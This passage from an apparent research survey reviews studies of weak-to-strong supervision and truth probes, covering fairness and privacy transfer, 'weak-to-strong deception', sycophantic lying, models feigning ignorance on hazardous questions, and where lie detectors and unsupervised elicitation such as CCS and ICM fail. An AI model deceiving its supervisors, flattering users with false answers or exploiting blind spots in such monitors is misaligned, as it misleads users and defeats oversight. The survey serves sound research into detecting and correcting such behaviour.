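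For toxicity, the models continued passages of text, and an automatic service scored how toxic the continuations were. The supervisor had learned from nontoxic passages, and the student learned from the supervisor's output. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model, so the student closed 63% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report 0.373, which is the share that remained.

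This effect is larger and concerns what a model writes rather than how it classifies. A bigger model may also continue a harmless passage more sensibly for reasons unrelated to values. Another model rates the toxicity, so a student can surpass its supervisor only according to that model's ratings.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Values such as fairness don't always come with a right answer for each example. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student could nevertheless become fairer, more robust or more private than its supervisor. In their main experiments, they used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. They compared ordinary training of both models with training that added a penalty or safeguard for the supervisor alone or for both models.

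In the fairness test, the models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Unfairness was the gap between the shares of men and women whom a model predicted to be high earners. Under ordinary training, the student was as unfair as its supervisor. Penalizing the supervisor for this gap made both models fairer, but the student was still no fairer than its supervisor. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when it trained with its own fairness penalty. The gap shrank by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5%.

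The student needed this extra instruction because the supervisor's bias is a systematic error that a student can represent, and nothing in the weak labels or the unlabeled records marks it as wrong. Accurate labels wouldn't remove the bias either, because a perfect predictor of income fails this test of fairness if more men than women in the data really are high earners. The result is evidence against the hope that fairness emerges from weak labels, but it also shows that weak labels needn't prevent a fairness penalty from working.

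Robustness improved more readily. One test used film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, with their sentiment unchanged. The student outscored its supervisor under all three kinds of training, for example 75% to 72% when only the supervisor had the extra training. A larger model has probably been pretrained on enough varied prose to recognize that the original and the rewrite mean the same thing. Expansion also relies on that ability, so this result is some evidence that one of its requirements is met.

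The researchers also tested text altered to fool a classifier. Extra training raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and a student without that training no longer surpassed it. Giving the student the same training restored its lead, but the lead vanished again when the supervisor had 70 million parameters instead of 14 million.

Privacy got worse in every case. The researchers fine-tuned the models on emails from the energy company Enron, gave them the start of an email and measured how much of the real continuation they reproduced:

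| Training | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary for both | 18% | 45% |
| Privacy safeguard for the supervisor | 14% | 44% |
| Privacy safeguard for both | 14% | 26% |

Lower is better, so the student was always less private than its supervisor. Even the ceiling model was no more private than the small supervisor. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that larger models memorize more, and that a safeguard on the supervisor's training data doesn't protect the separate data the student trains on.

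Privacy depends on what a model has memorized, which the labels on emails don't describe, so the conditions for correcting labels don't apply to it. The conference version, by Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), reports the same overall pattern, with gains in fairness and robustness, but not privacy, when both models have the extra training.

### Admitting ignorance

Some researchers use "honesty" to mean that a model answers when it knows the answer and admits ignorance when it doesn't. This is narrower than reporting what one believes, but a developer can get trusted labels for it by checking the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained models for this kind of honesty with a very small supervisor.

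The supervisor is a three-layer network that takes the language model's activations as input and ranks its candidate answers. It learned from 2,000 questions with trusted answers in each of three datasets. In its training data, a correct answer scored 3 points and a wrong answer 0. An "I don't know" answer scored 2 points if the model lacked the knowledge to answer and 1 if it had it. The supervisor then chose answers to questions without trusted labels, also using the probability the model assigned to each answer, and the model trained on those choices.

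Xie and colleagues measured how often a model admitted ignorance on questions it couldn't answer, and how often it refused to answer ones it could. Their honesty score averages the first rate with 100 minus the second. A model that never admits ignorance scores 50, as does one that always does. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had these results:

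| Method | Admits ignorance when it should | Refuses when it knows | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prompt | 3.7% | 8.1% | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the 2,000 trusted labels | 47.6% | 13.0% | 67.3 |
| Training on the supervisor's choices | 60.2% | 15.3% | 72.5 |

Using the supervisor only to pick among the model's answers, without the final training, gave 70.8. Training the student on the supervisor's choices therefore added 1.7 points, and it added 1.0 to 1.8 points in the other five cases where the paper compares these steps. Most of the improvement came earlier, from finding and using a signal already in the model's activations.

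This supports the view that a pretrained representation contains a rough signal of whether the model can answer a question correctly, and that a modest number of trusted labels is enough to find it. It doesn't test learning from a biased human supervisor, because the small network was trained directly on checked answers.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, replace most of the trusted labels with self-consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They then adjust the resulting confidence with labels for whether answers are correct, and report near-optimal results with 1,000 such labels, about 0.18% of the full set. Self-consistency is a compatibility score with the usual weakness that a model with a firm misconception repeats it every time. The trusted labels are meant to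 show how far to rely on consistency, but a thousand may be too few to reveal a misconception that affects only a rare topic.

### Confidently wrong where the supervisor is unsure

Average accuracy can hide where a student's remaining errors fall. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for errors in the supervisor's *blind spots*. In these errors, the student confidently prefers the worse answer (it scores the better one below 0.25), while the supervisor has no clear preference (its score is between 0.25 and 0.75). Each model's score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the two answers.

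A Llama model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, using harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic or PKU-SafeRLHF. The supervisor learned either by imitating preferred answers or by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that a reward model scores highly. The student then learned from the supervisor's labels in one of the same two ways, giving four combinations for each dataset.

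When both models were trained by reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, 45.7% of the student's errors were confident errors in blind spots. The share was below 2% for the other three combinations of training methods on that dataset. On Anthropic's data, the highest share was 16.2%, with a supervisor trained by imitation and a student trained by reinforcement learning. The supervisor's training method therefore affects where the student fails, but neither method was safer on both datasets.

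Osooli and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of blind-spot errors. The best candidate was how much the student's confidence varied when they repeated the supervisor's labeling. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme setting. They describe this analysis as exploratory and haven't tested whether reducing the variation would prevent any errors.

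A more basic problem is that the students were barely better than chance, if at all. They got between 2,339 and 2,802 of 5,000 test comparisons wrong, an accuracy of 44% to 53%. These figures are not evidence of a capable student that understands harm except in its supervisor's blind spots. The experiment offers a useful way to sort errors, but it leaves open whether a student that had learned harmlessness would show the same pattern.

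### When a second goal pulls the other way

Developers usually train for several goals at once, and a student may have to give up some harmlessness to become more helpful. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked where the student gives up that harmlessness. They worried that it might behave well where its supervisor can tell good behavior from bad and behave badly where the supervisor can't, which they call *weak-to-strong deception*.

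Supervisors learned from 4,000 trusted harmlessness comparisons and then produced weak labels for another 4,000, which were used to train students. A further 4,000 were used for testing. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, and later experiments added Mistral and Llama models. Some students learned only harmlessness. Others also had a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for judging harmful answers to be better or an extra 4,000 comparisons about helpfulness.

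The researchers then collected the test examples that a student got right without the second goal but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these examples for which the large model, when trained on trusted labels, gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75 and the supervisor, also trained on trusted labels, does not. In the reward-modeling experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened.

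Part of the rise in the deception score is automatic, because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. But for one supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of things only the student knew. They take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive, and suggest that a student can detect what its supervisor knows.

A simpler explanation also fits, and it doesn't require the student to have any idea of what its supervisor knows. By the paper's definition, the supervisor doesn't "know" an example if it gives the correct answer a probability below 0.75, which includes every example it gets wrong. A student trained on weak labels can be right about the examples its supervisor gets wrong only by going against the kind of label the supervisor would give. Those correct answers are likely to be the least secure, so any competing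 pressure will overturn them first.

The paper's own example looks like this. A user asks how to steal electricity, and one of the two answers gives instructions. The probabilities for the safe answer were:

| Model | Probability for the safe answer |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.43 |
| Large model trained on trusted labels | 0.99 |
| Student trained on harmlessness alone | 0.53 |
| Student also trained on helpfulness | 0.30 |

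The large model can clearly distinguish the safe answer, but training on weak labels raised its probability of choosing that answer to only just above one half. A moderate push toward helpfulness was then enough to reverse its choice.

Keeping only the weak labels that were both correct and confident didn't lower the deception scores. Yang and colleagues see this as a hint of a deeper mechanism. A lack of support would also produce this result, since the filter removes every label from the region where the student's answers are insecure. Having the small model supervise a medium one, which then supervised the large one, did lower the deception scores and also raised accuracy, probably because the medium model gave better labels in part of that region.

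A small trial with honesty showed the same pattern. The GPT-2 students were meant to admit ignorance on unanswerable questions, with helpfulness as the competing goal. Some of their failures were again on questions where their supervisors were unsure. The trial used only 400 test examples, and all of the paper's results come from single training runs.

These experiments count against relying on a student's corrections once other goals enter its training, whatever the mechanism. An average improvement in harmlessness may rest on many answers that are barely right, like the one about electricity. For the chat service, the two hundred trusted labels would help more on messages where the rater hesitates than on a random sample, because those answers most need support. The service can observe hesitation, but that doesn't help with messages the rater confidently gets wrong.

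## Honesty: whether truth is represented the same way everywhere

If a language model represents truth the same way for every subject, correct labels on easy statements could teach it to recognize falsehoods that its supervisor misses. But correct labels on geography do little to help it judge a user's pet theory if it represents truth differently for the two. Researchers test whether the representation is shared by training a linear probe on one kind of example and measuring its AUROC on another.

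### What the labels record

An honest model can still be wrong, and probing experiments differ in whether they measure honesty or truth. Some label statements as true or false, regardless of who wrote them. Others label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, so a sincere mistake is labeled the same way as a lie. Labels measure honesty only if they compare an answer with what the model says when it is under no pressure.

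Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that simple true and false statements separate along a line in a model's activations. Researchers now call this line a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked that this separation comes from pretraining and not from the probe. Four types of probe separated true from false statements about animals perfectly in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the model had random weights instead, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

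### One direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found little sign of a shared direction. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. They then compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The probes trained on two of the trivia sets had a cosine above 0.7, and they transferred between those sets.

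Probes trained on a mixture of six of the sets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh alone. A weighted sum of the directions from the other six sets also did worse than that probe, even with weights fitted to labels from the seventh set.

These labels record whether an answer is correct, which may explain part of the failure. A model can get a sum wrong by miscalculating and a trivia question wrong because it never learned the answer. The two kinds of mistake could produce different internal patterns even in a model with a single representation of what it takes to be true.

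Bao and colleagues used labeled statements instead, and found that how consistently truth is represented depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, such as a statement that a city is not in a given country. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, counted as success.

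They also used a probe trained on simple statements to screen a model's answers to trivia questions. It kept 80% of the answers and raised the share of correct ones from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, so the direction transferred only weakly to a new task.

A probe can also learn a rule that merely coincides with truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer, or processing stage, of a model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly, but with negated sentences it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. This would happen if the probe tracked whether the city and the country belong together, because adding "not" makes a sentence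 about a matching pair false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

The direction was weaker, even in later layers, when judging a statement took a few steps of computation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but a probe trained on two-city lists, which a model can judge without really counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. The model had the necessary facts, since the cities and countries came from the same data. In arithmetic, probes did well on equations with one operation and much worse on those with two or three.

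The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, and harder statements were also longer, so a bigger model might keep the same truth direction for statements that require more steps. But the pattern is a problem for a student with a human supervisor, because people also make more mistakes when a judgment takes several steps, and those are the statements where correct labels on simple facts helped the probe least.

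### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

According to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, both sides of the dispute are partly right. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work on a single subject. A probe trained on one subject picks up some mixture of them. They built test sets for five kinds of truth:

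| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

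The ethical examples come from the ETHICS benchmark and cover conduct that people generally agree on. In these examples, "true" means the assistant's verdict matches the common one.

In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Some probes also worked when the model deceived somebody to reach a goal, for instance by concealing insider trading.

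Ying and colleagues then tested *sycophantic lying*, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. The model first answers a science question with no context. A user who claims to be, for example, a Stanford physics professor then asks the same question and states a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, its reply counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the professor states the model's original answer, and the model repeats it.

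The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detects agreement can't tell them apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution with its sycophancy data, where genuine agreements make up 29% of the honest examples.

In a second test, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

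Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on both tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes also transferred poorly in the other direction. One trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

A model that defers to a professor may have changed its mind rather than lied. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, mostly on questions where it was less confident, which is where deferring to an expert is reasonable. But the probes still failed when Ying and colleagues kept only the examples where the model had been fairly confident and, in a separate check, only those where its first answer had been correct. This makes sincere deference a less likely explanation for the failure, though a model can be fairly confident and still persuadable.

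A single probe trained on examples from all the domains did well on all of them, about as well as the best probe for each. So the failures show that training on one domain doesn't find the general direction, not that there isn't one.

### Comparing probes by the scores they give

The probes for different kinds of truth transferred well even though the ordinary cosine between their directions was close to zero. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in these data falls in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ wildly in the thousands of remaining dimensions without giving different scores to any real example. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the test data vary. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, the weighted similarity is

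$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, in two dimensions, the probes $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the weighted similarity is 0.998, and the probes rank real examples almost identically.

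Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Directions that look orthogonal, like those Azizian and colleagues found, may be more alike than they seem. But this doesn't explain away their main result, because their probes also failed when scoring new tasks.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the fit is so close. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and a probe's scores for them form two bell curves with centers $s$ standard deviations apart. Then

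$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{weighted similarity} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the comparison is with a nearly perfect probe for the test domain. Both curves flatten out as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. At $s = 0.5$, 1 and 2, the similarity is 0.24, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92.

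The same near-straight line appeared for probes that classify gender, so it isn't specific to truth. A developer also can't use it to predict how well a probe will transfer to an unlabeled domain, because the calculation needs a probe trained on correct labels from that domain. A probe that agrees closely with a nearly perfect one is bound to be accurate. The measure helps explain which kinds of truth a model represents similarly, but it requires labels for every kind being compared.

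### How chat training separates flattery from falsehood

Ying and colleagues compared models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. In the pretrained versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly.

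Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models flatter more than pretrained ones. The evidence is a correlation, and the pretrained models' 0.74 was already weak. If the shift is real, the training that makes a model useful as an assistant also makes its flattery harder to detect using correct labels on plain facts.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the idea that sycophancy and falsehood are separate inside the model. Pandey studied *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the heads that responded most to false statements were also among the most responsive when a user stated a wrong belief. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to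 70%. So the small model apparently still detected the user's error, and the shared heads helped it correct the user.

Probes also transferred better in Pandey's study. Probes trained on users' right and wrong beliefs and tested on plain statements scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a small Qwen model. Pandey attributes the contrast with Ying and colleagues' results to overfitting in probes that use every dimension of the activations. But the probes in this transfer test were also logistic regressions on the full activations, so the explanation doesn't fit well.

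A more likely reason is that the two studies measure at different moments. Pandey's probe reads the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model answers, and its label is whether the user is wrong, which concerns the truth of a statement. Ying and colleagues read the model's reply and label whether the model has gone back on its own answer, which concerns honesty. A model could represent a user's mistake like any other falsehood and still represent its own flattering reply differently. If so, the truth is available inside the model, but a probe trained on facts may not detect when the model withholds it.

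Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. The rate of sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, but transfer between sycophancy and falsehood hardly changed. Better behavior therefore doesn't show that the underlying representation has changed. When users asked for agreement on matters of opinion, the direction was nearly at right angles to the one for facts, so even a perfect detector of falsehood might be little help in detecting flattery about opinions.

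### A general direction the model may not use

To find both general and domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The resulting general directions were at right angles to one another and accurate across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. After they removed the general directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain, but their accuracy mostly fell to near chance in the others.

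They then tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers. They pushed the activations of Llama-8B along each direction and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Directions for single domains multiplied those odds by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them slightly, by a factor of about 0.93.

The effects are small in both cases, and the test covered only factual questions, which favors directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. That would be enough for monitoring a model, but it would weaken the hope that a student trained on weak labels will settle on the general direction because that is how the model represents truth.

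The pretend-dishonest test gives another reason for doubt. Its labels count false statements as honest, so a probe that tracked literal truth would rank the statements backwards. The probe trained on all domains ranked them correctly, so its direction doesn't simply measure truth. It may be closer to measuring whether a statement is what the assistant ought to say in that situation.

### Truth under the cluster and expansion conditions

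The cluster condition requires true and false statements to form separate dense groups. In the plots by Azizian and colleagues, activations cluster clearly by task, with biology questions apart from mathematics, and the difference between right and wrong answers is secondary. Ying and colleagues likewise found true and false examples mixed together along the directions in which activations vary most. A learner that grouped examples by their most visible structure would therefore sort them by subject rather than truth, which counts against the cluster condition across domains. Poulis and colleagues did find clean clusters within simple factual statements, but they used labels to choose the directions in which to view the activations.

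Expansion doesn't require visible clusters. None of these studies measured expansion, but transfer bears on whether a student would treat mislabeled examples and their correctly labeled neighbors alike. The evidence is favorable among the five kinds of truth. If a supervisor is weak on logic but reliable on definitions and geography, a student that learns truth from the reliable labels would probably apply it to logic too.

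Sycophantic lies are different, and human supervisors are most likely to misjudge them because people tend to accept answers that confirm what they believe. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 of a chat service's answers for honesty. The rater judges 800 plain factual answers correctly. The other 200 agree with something the user said, and the rater approves them all, although 100 are lies. A student that learned only from the 800 correct labels would do little better than chance on the other 200.

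The student could also learn to approve those 100 lies without misjudging any plain answer. Ying and colleagues found directions that classify sycophantic lies accurately but are close to chance in other domains. A student could use such a direction to copy the rater's mistake, which expansion is supposed to prevent. Ying and colleagues trained their probes only on correct labels, so this conclusion is an inference from their results, but it counts against expansion in the cases where honesty most needs it.

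### Labels from the hard cases

Defenders of a general truth direction can point out that a probe trained on every domain finds one, but training that probe took correct labels from the hard domains. A student with a misled supervisor has only wrong labels there. When Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training mixture, performance fell, and Ying and colleagues themselves warn that new kinds of deception may evade a broadly trained detector.

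Labels from hard cases may be easier to get than this suggests, because a case can be hard for the probe and easy for a person. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the character. The pretend-dishonest test uses the opposite convention, so a probe can't satisfy both definitions by tracking one thing.

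Most existing probes seemed to work until the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character description. They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience, using questions such as 7 + 6 where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. These were the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate descriptions | Same description | Wrong answer obeys the format |
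|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, some under orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, except one that generally ranked answers backwards. The new probe in the last row differs from the one above it mainly because it was also trained on examples where the model is told to give the incorrect answer. Obeying in those examples means giving a false answer, so the probe can't learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

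This required no expert labels, since the questions were about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, yet the probe also worked on characters that were not in its training data. A developer can create pressure to lie on questions with known answers and hope that the result transfers to questions without known answers. But the method works only against confusions that somebody has thought of. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all of the researchers' tests for such confusions but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

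The strictest test of honesty compares honest and dishonest replies that use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used cases where a model responds to hazardous questions with "I do not know the answer." This is sometimes true, but in other cases the model has shown elsewhere that it does know. Directions built from role-played honest and deceptive characters scored about 0.72 at separating these cases in Llama-3.3-70B, within the range that random directions reached. They mostly tracked the wording of a denial, which could not distinguish identical replies.

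A direction built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.79, just above that range. It also worked in a Mistral model, barely worked in a Qwen model, and failed in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so these results don't establish that the direction tracks the model's knowledge. Broader training data isn't always better, since Al Zami and colleagues also found that pooling more kinds of role-play question gave a worse direction (0.881) than using the best single kind (0.911).

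Sycophancy has an advantage over other hard cases because developers can label it without asking a person which replies are lies. Ying and colleagues did this by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion. A chat service could do the same for questions its raters can't judge, and use the results to correct raters who approve flattering answers. This works when the developer can remove the source of the pressure to lie, such as a stated belief or a claimed degree.

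The comparison fails if the model gives everyone the same false answer because most people believe it. That answer stays the same with and without the user's opinion, so it counts as honest. A probe may not help either. Bao and colleagues caution that truth probes probably detect a mixture of what is true and what people widely accept, since models learn from human writing. The two coincide for most of the statements in these experiments, so the results don't show which one a probe would detect when they differ.

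## Finding truth without labels, and finding something else

A truth probe learns from correct labels, which nobody has for questions that people can't judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a direction that represents truth should give them opposite answers.

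### Opposite and confident answers

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. The two versions differ most obviously in their last word. To remove the effect of that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

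A linear probe then turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the one for "No", the loss for that question is

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes answers near 0.5. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is a compatibility score and doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle determine the right one.

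Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The direction also worked across tasks, with a probe trained on Amazon reviews averaging 71.8% on the other data sets.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed to find correct answers inside the model that were missing from its output. But starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt format rather than the wrong answers.

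A simpler method did almost as well, reaching 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, without any test of logic. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that truth is salient in these models, but it also suggests that the logical test contributed little.

### Almost anything passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that truth has no advantage under this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero on every question. A thousand questions have $2^{1000}$ possible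 sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss.

They proved a similar result for probes that are less than certain, using a slightly corrected loss. The idea is that swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ on some questions flips the answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss treats the two alike.

Compatibility helps a learner by ruling out candidate rules, but the negation test alone rules out none. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express all these rules, or that training would find them. The model's representation limits which directions the probe can express, and training tends to find the most salient of these, which may or may not be truth.

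Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many CCS probes perfectly separated the two words instead. A probe that detected only the word would fail the negation test, because both versions of a review contain the same word. These probes must have detected a combination of label and word, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", which the model evidently represented.

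In another experiment, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have only checked whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, without representing an opinion.

A third experiment removed that shortcut. Alice answered sample questions about the topics of short texts, and got the ones about companies wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give. The rest gave the right answers, although the probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate here.

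A natural fix is to remove the distracting feature first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and subtracts the averages within each group, which removes features the whole group shares. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this brought no appreciable gain when the distracting feature was an expert's opinion.

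### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together to the model. If the model sees every label except one, it should be able to predict the missing label. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the method maximizes

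$$\alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}\bigr) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions}) ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first term. Wen and colleagues call that term *mutual predictability*. Labels that follow one familiar idea, such as harmlessness, score well. So would the label "true" on everything, which is why the second term counts contradictions, such as calling answer A better than B and also B better than A.

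Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and let the model choose its label in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls.

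A change that lowers the score by 1 is therefore accepted about 90% of the time at first, and less than half the time after a thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and compared the results with other training labels and with CCS:

| Task | Trusted labels | One rater's labels | ICM | CCS |
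|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

On Alpaca, the advantage over the human labels is about 23 of 933 test comparisons. The gap was larger when the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, compared with 79.7% for ICM and 80.5% for training on correct labels.

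ICM's labels probably work by pointing to a concept the model already has. When Wen and colleagues replaced them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the models did worse. Random errors are usually easier for a student to overcome, but here the labels mainly served to identify the task, and ICM's errors were at least consistent with the model's own concept of it.

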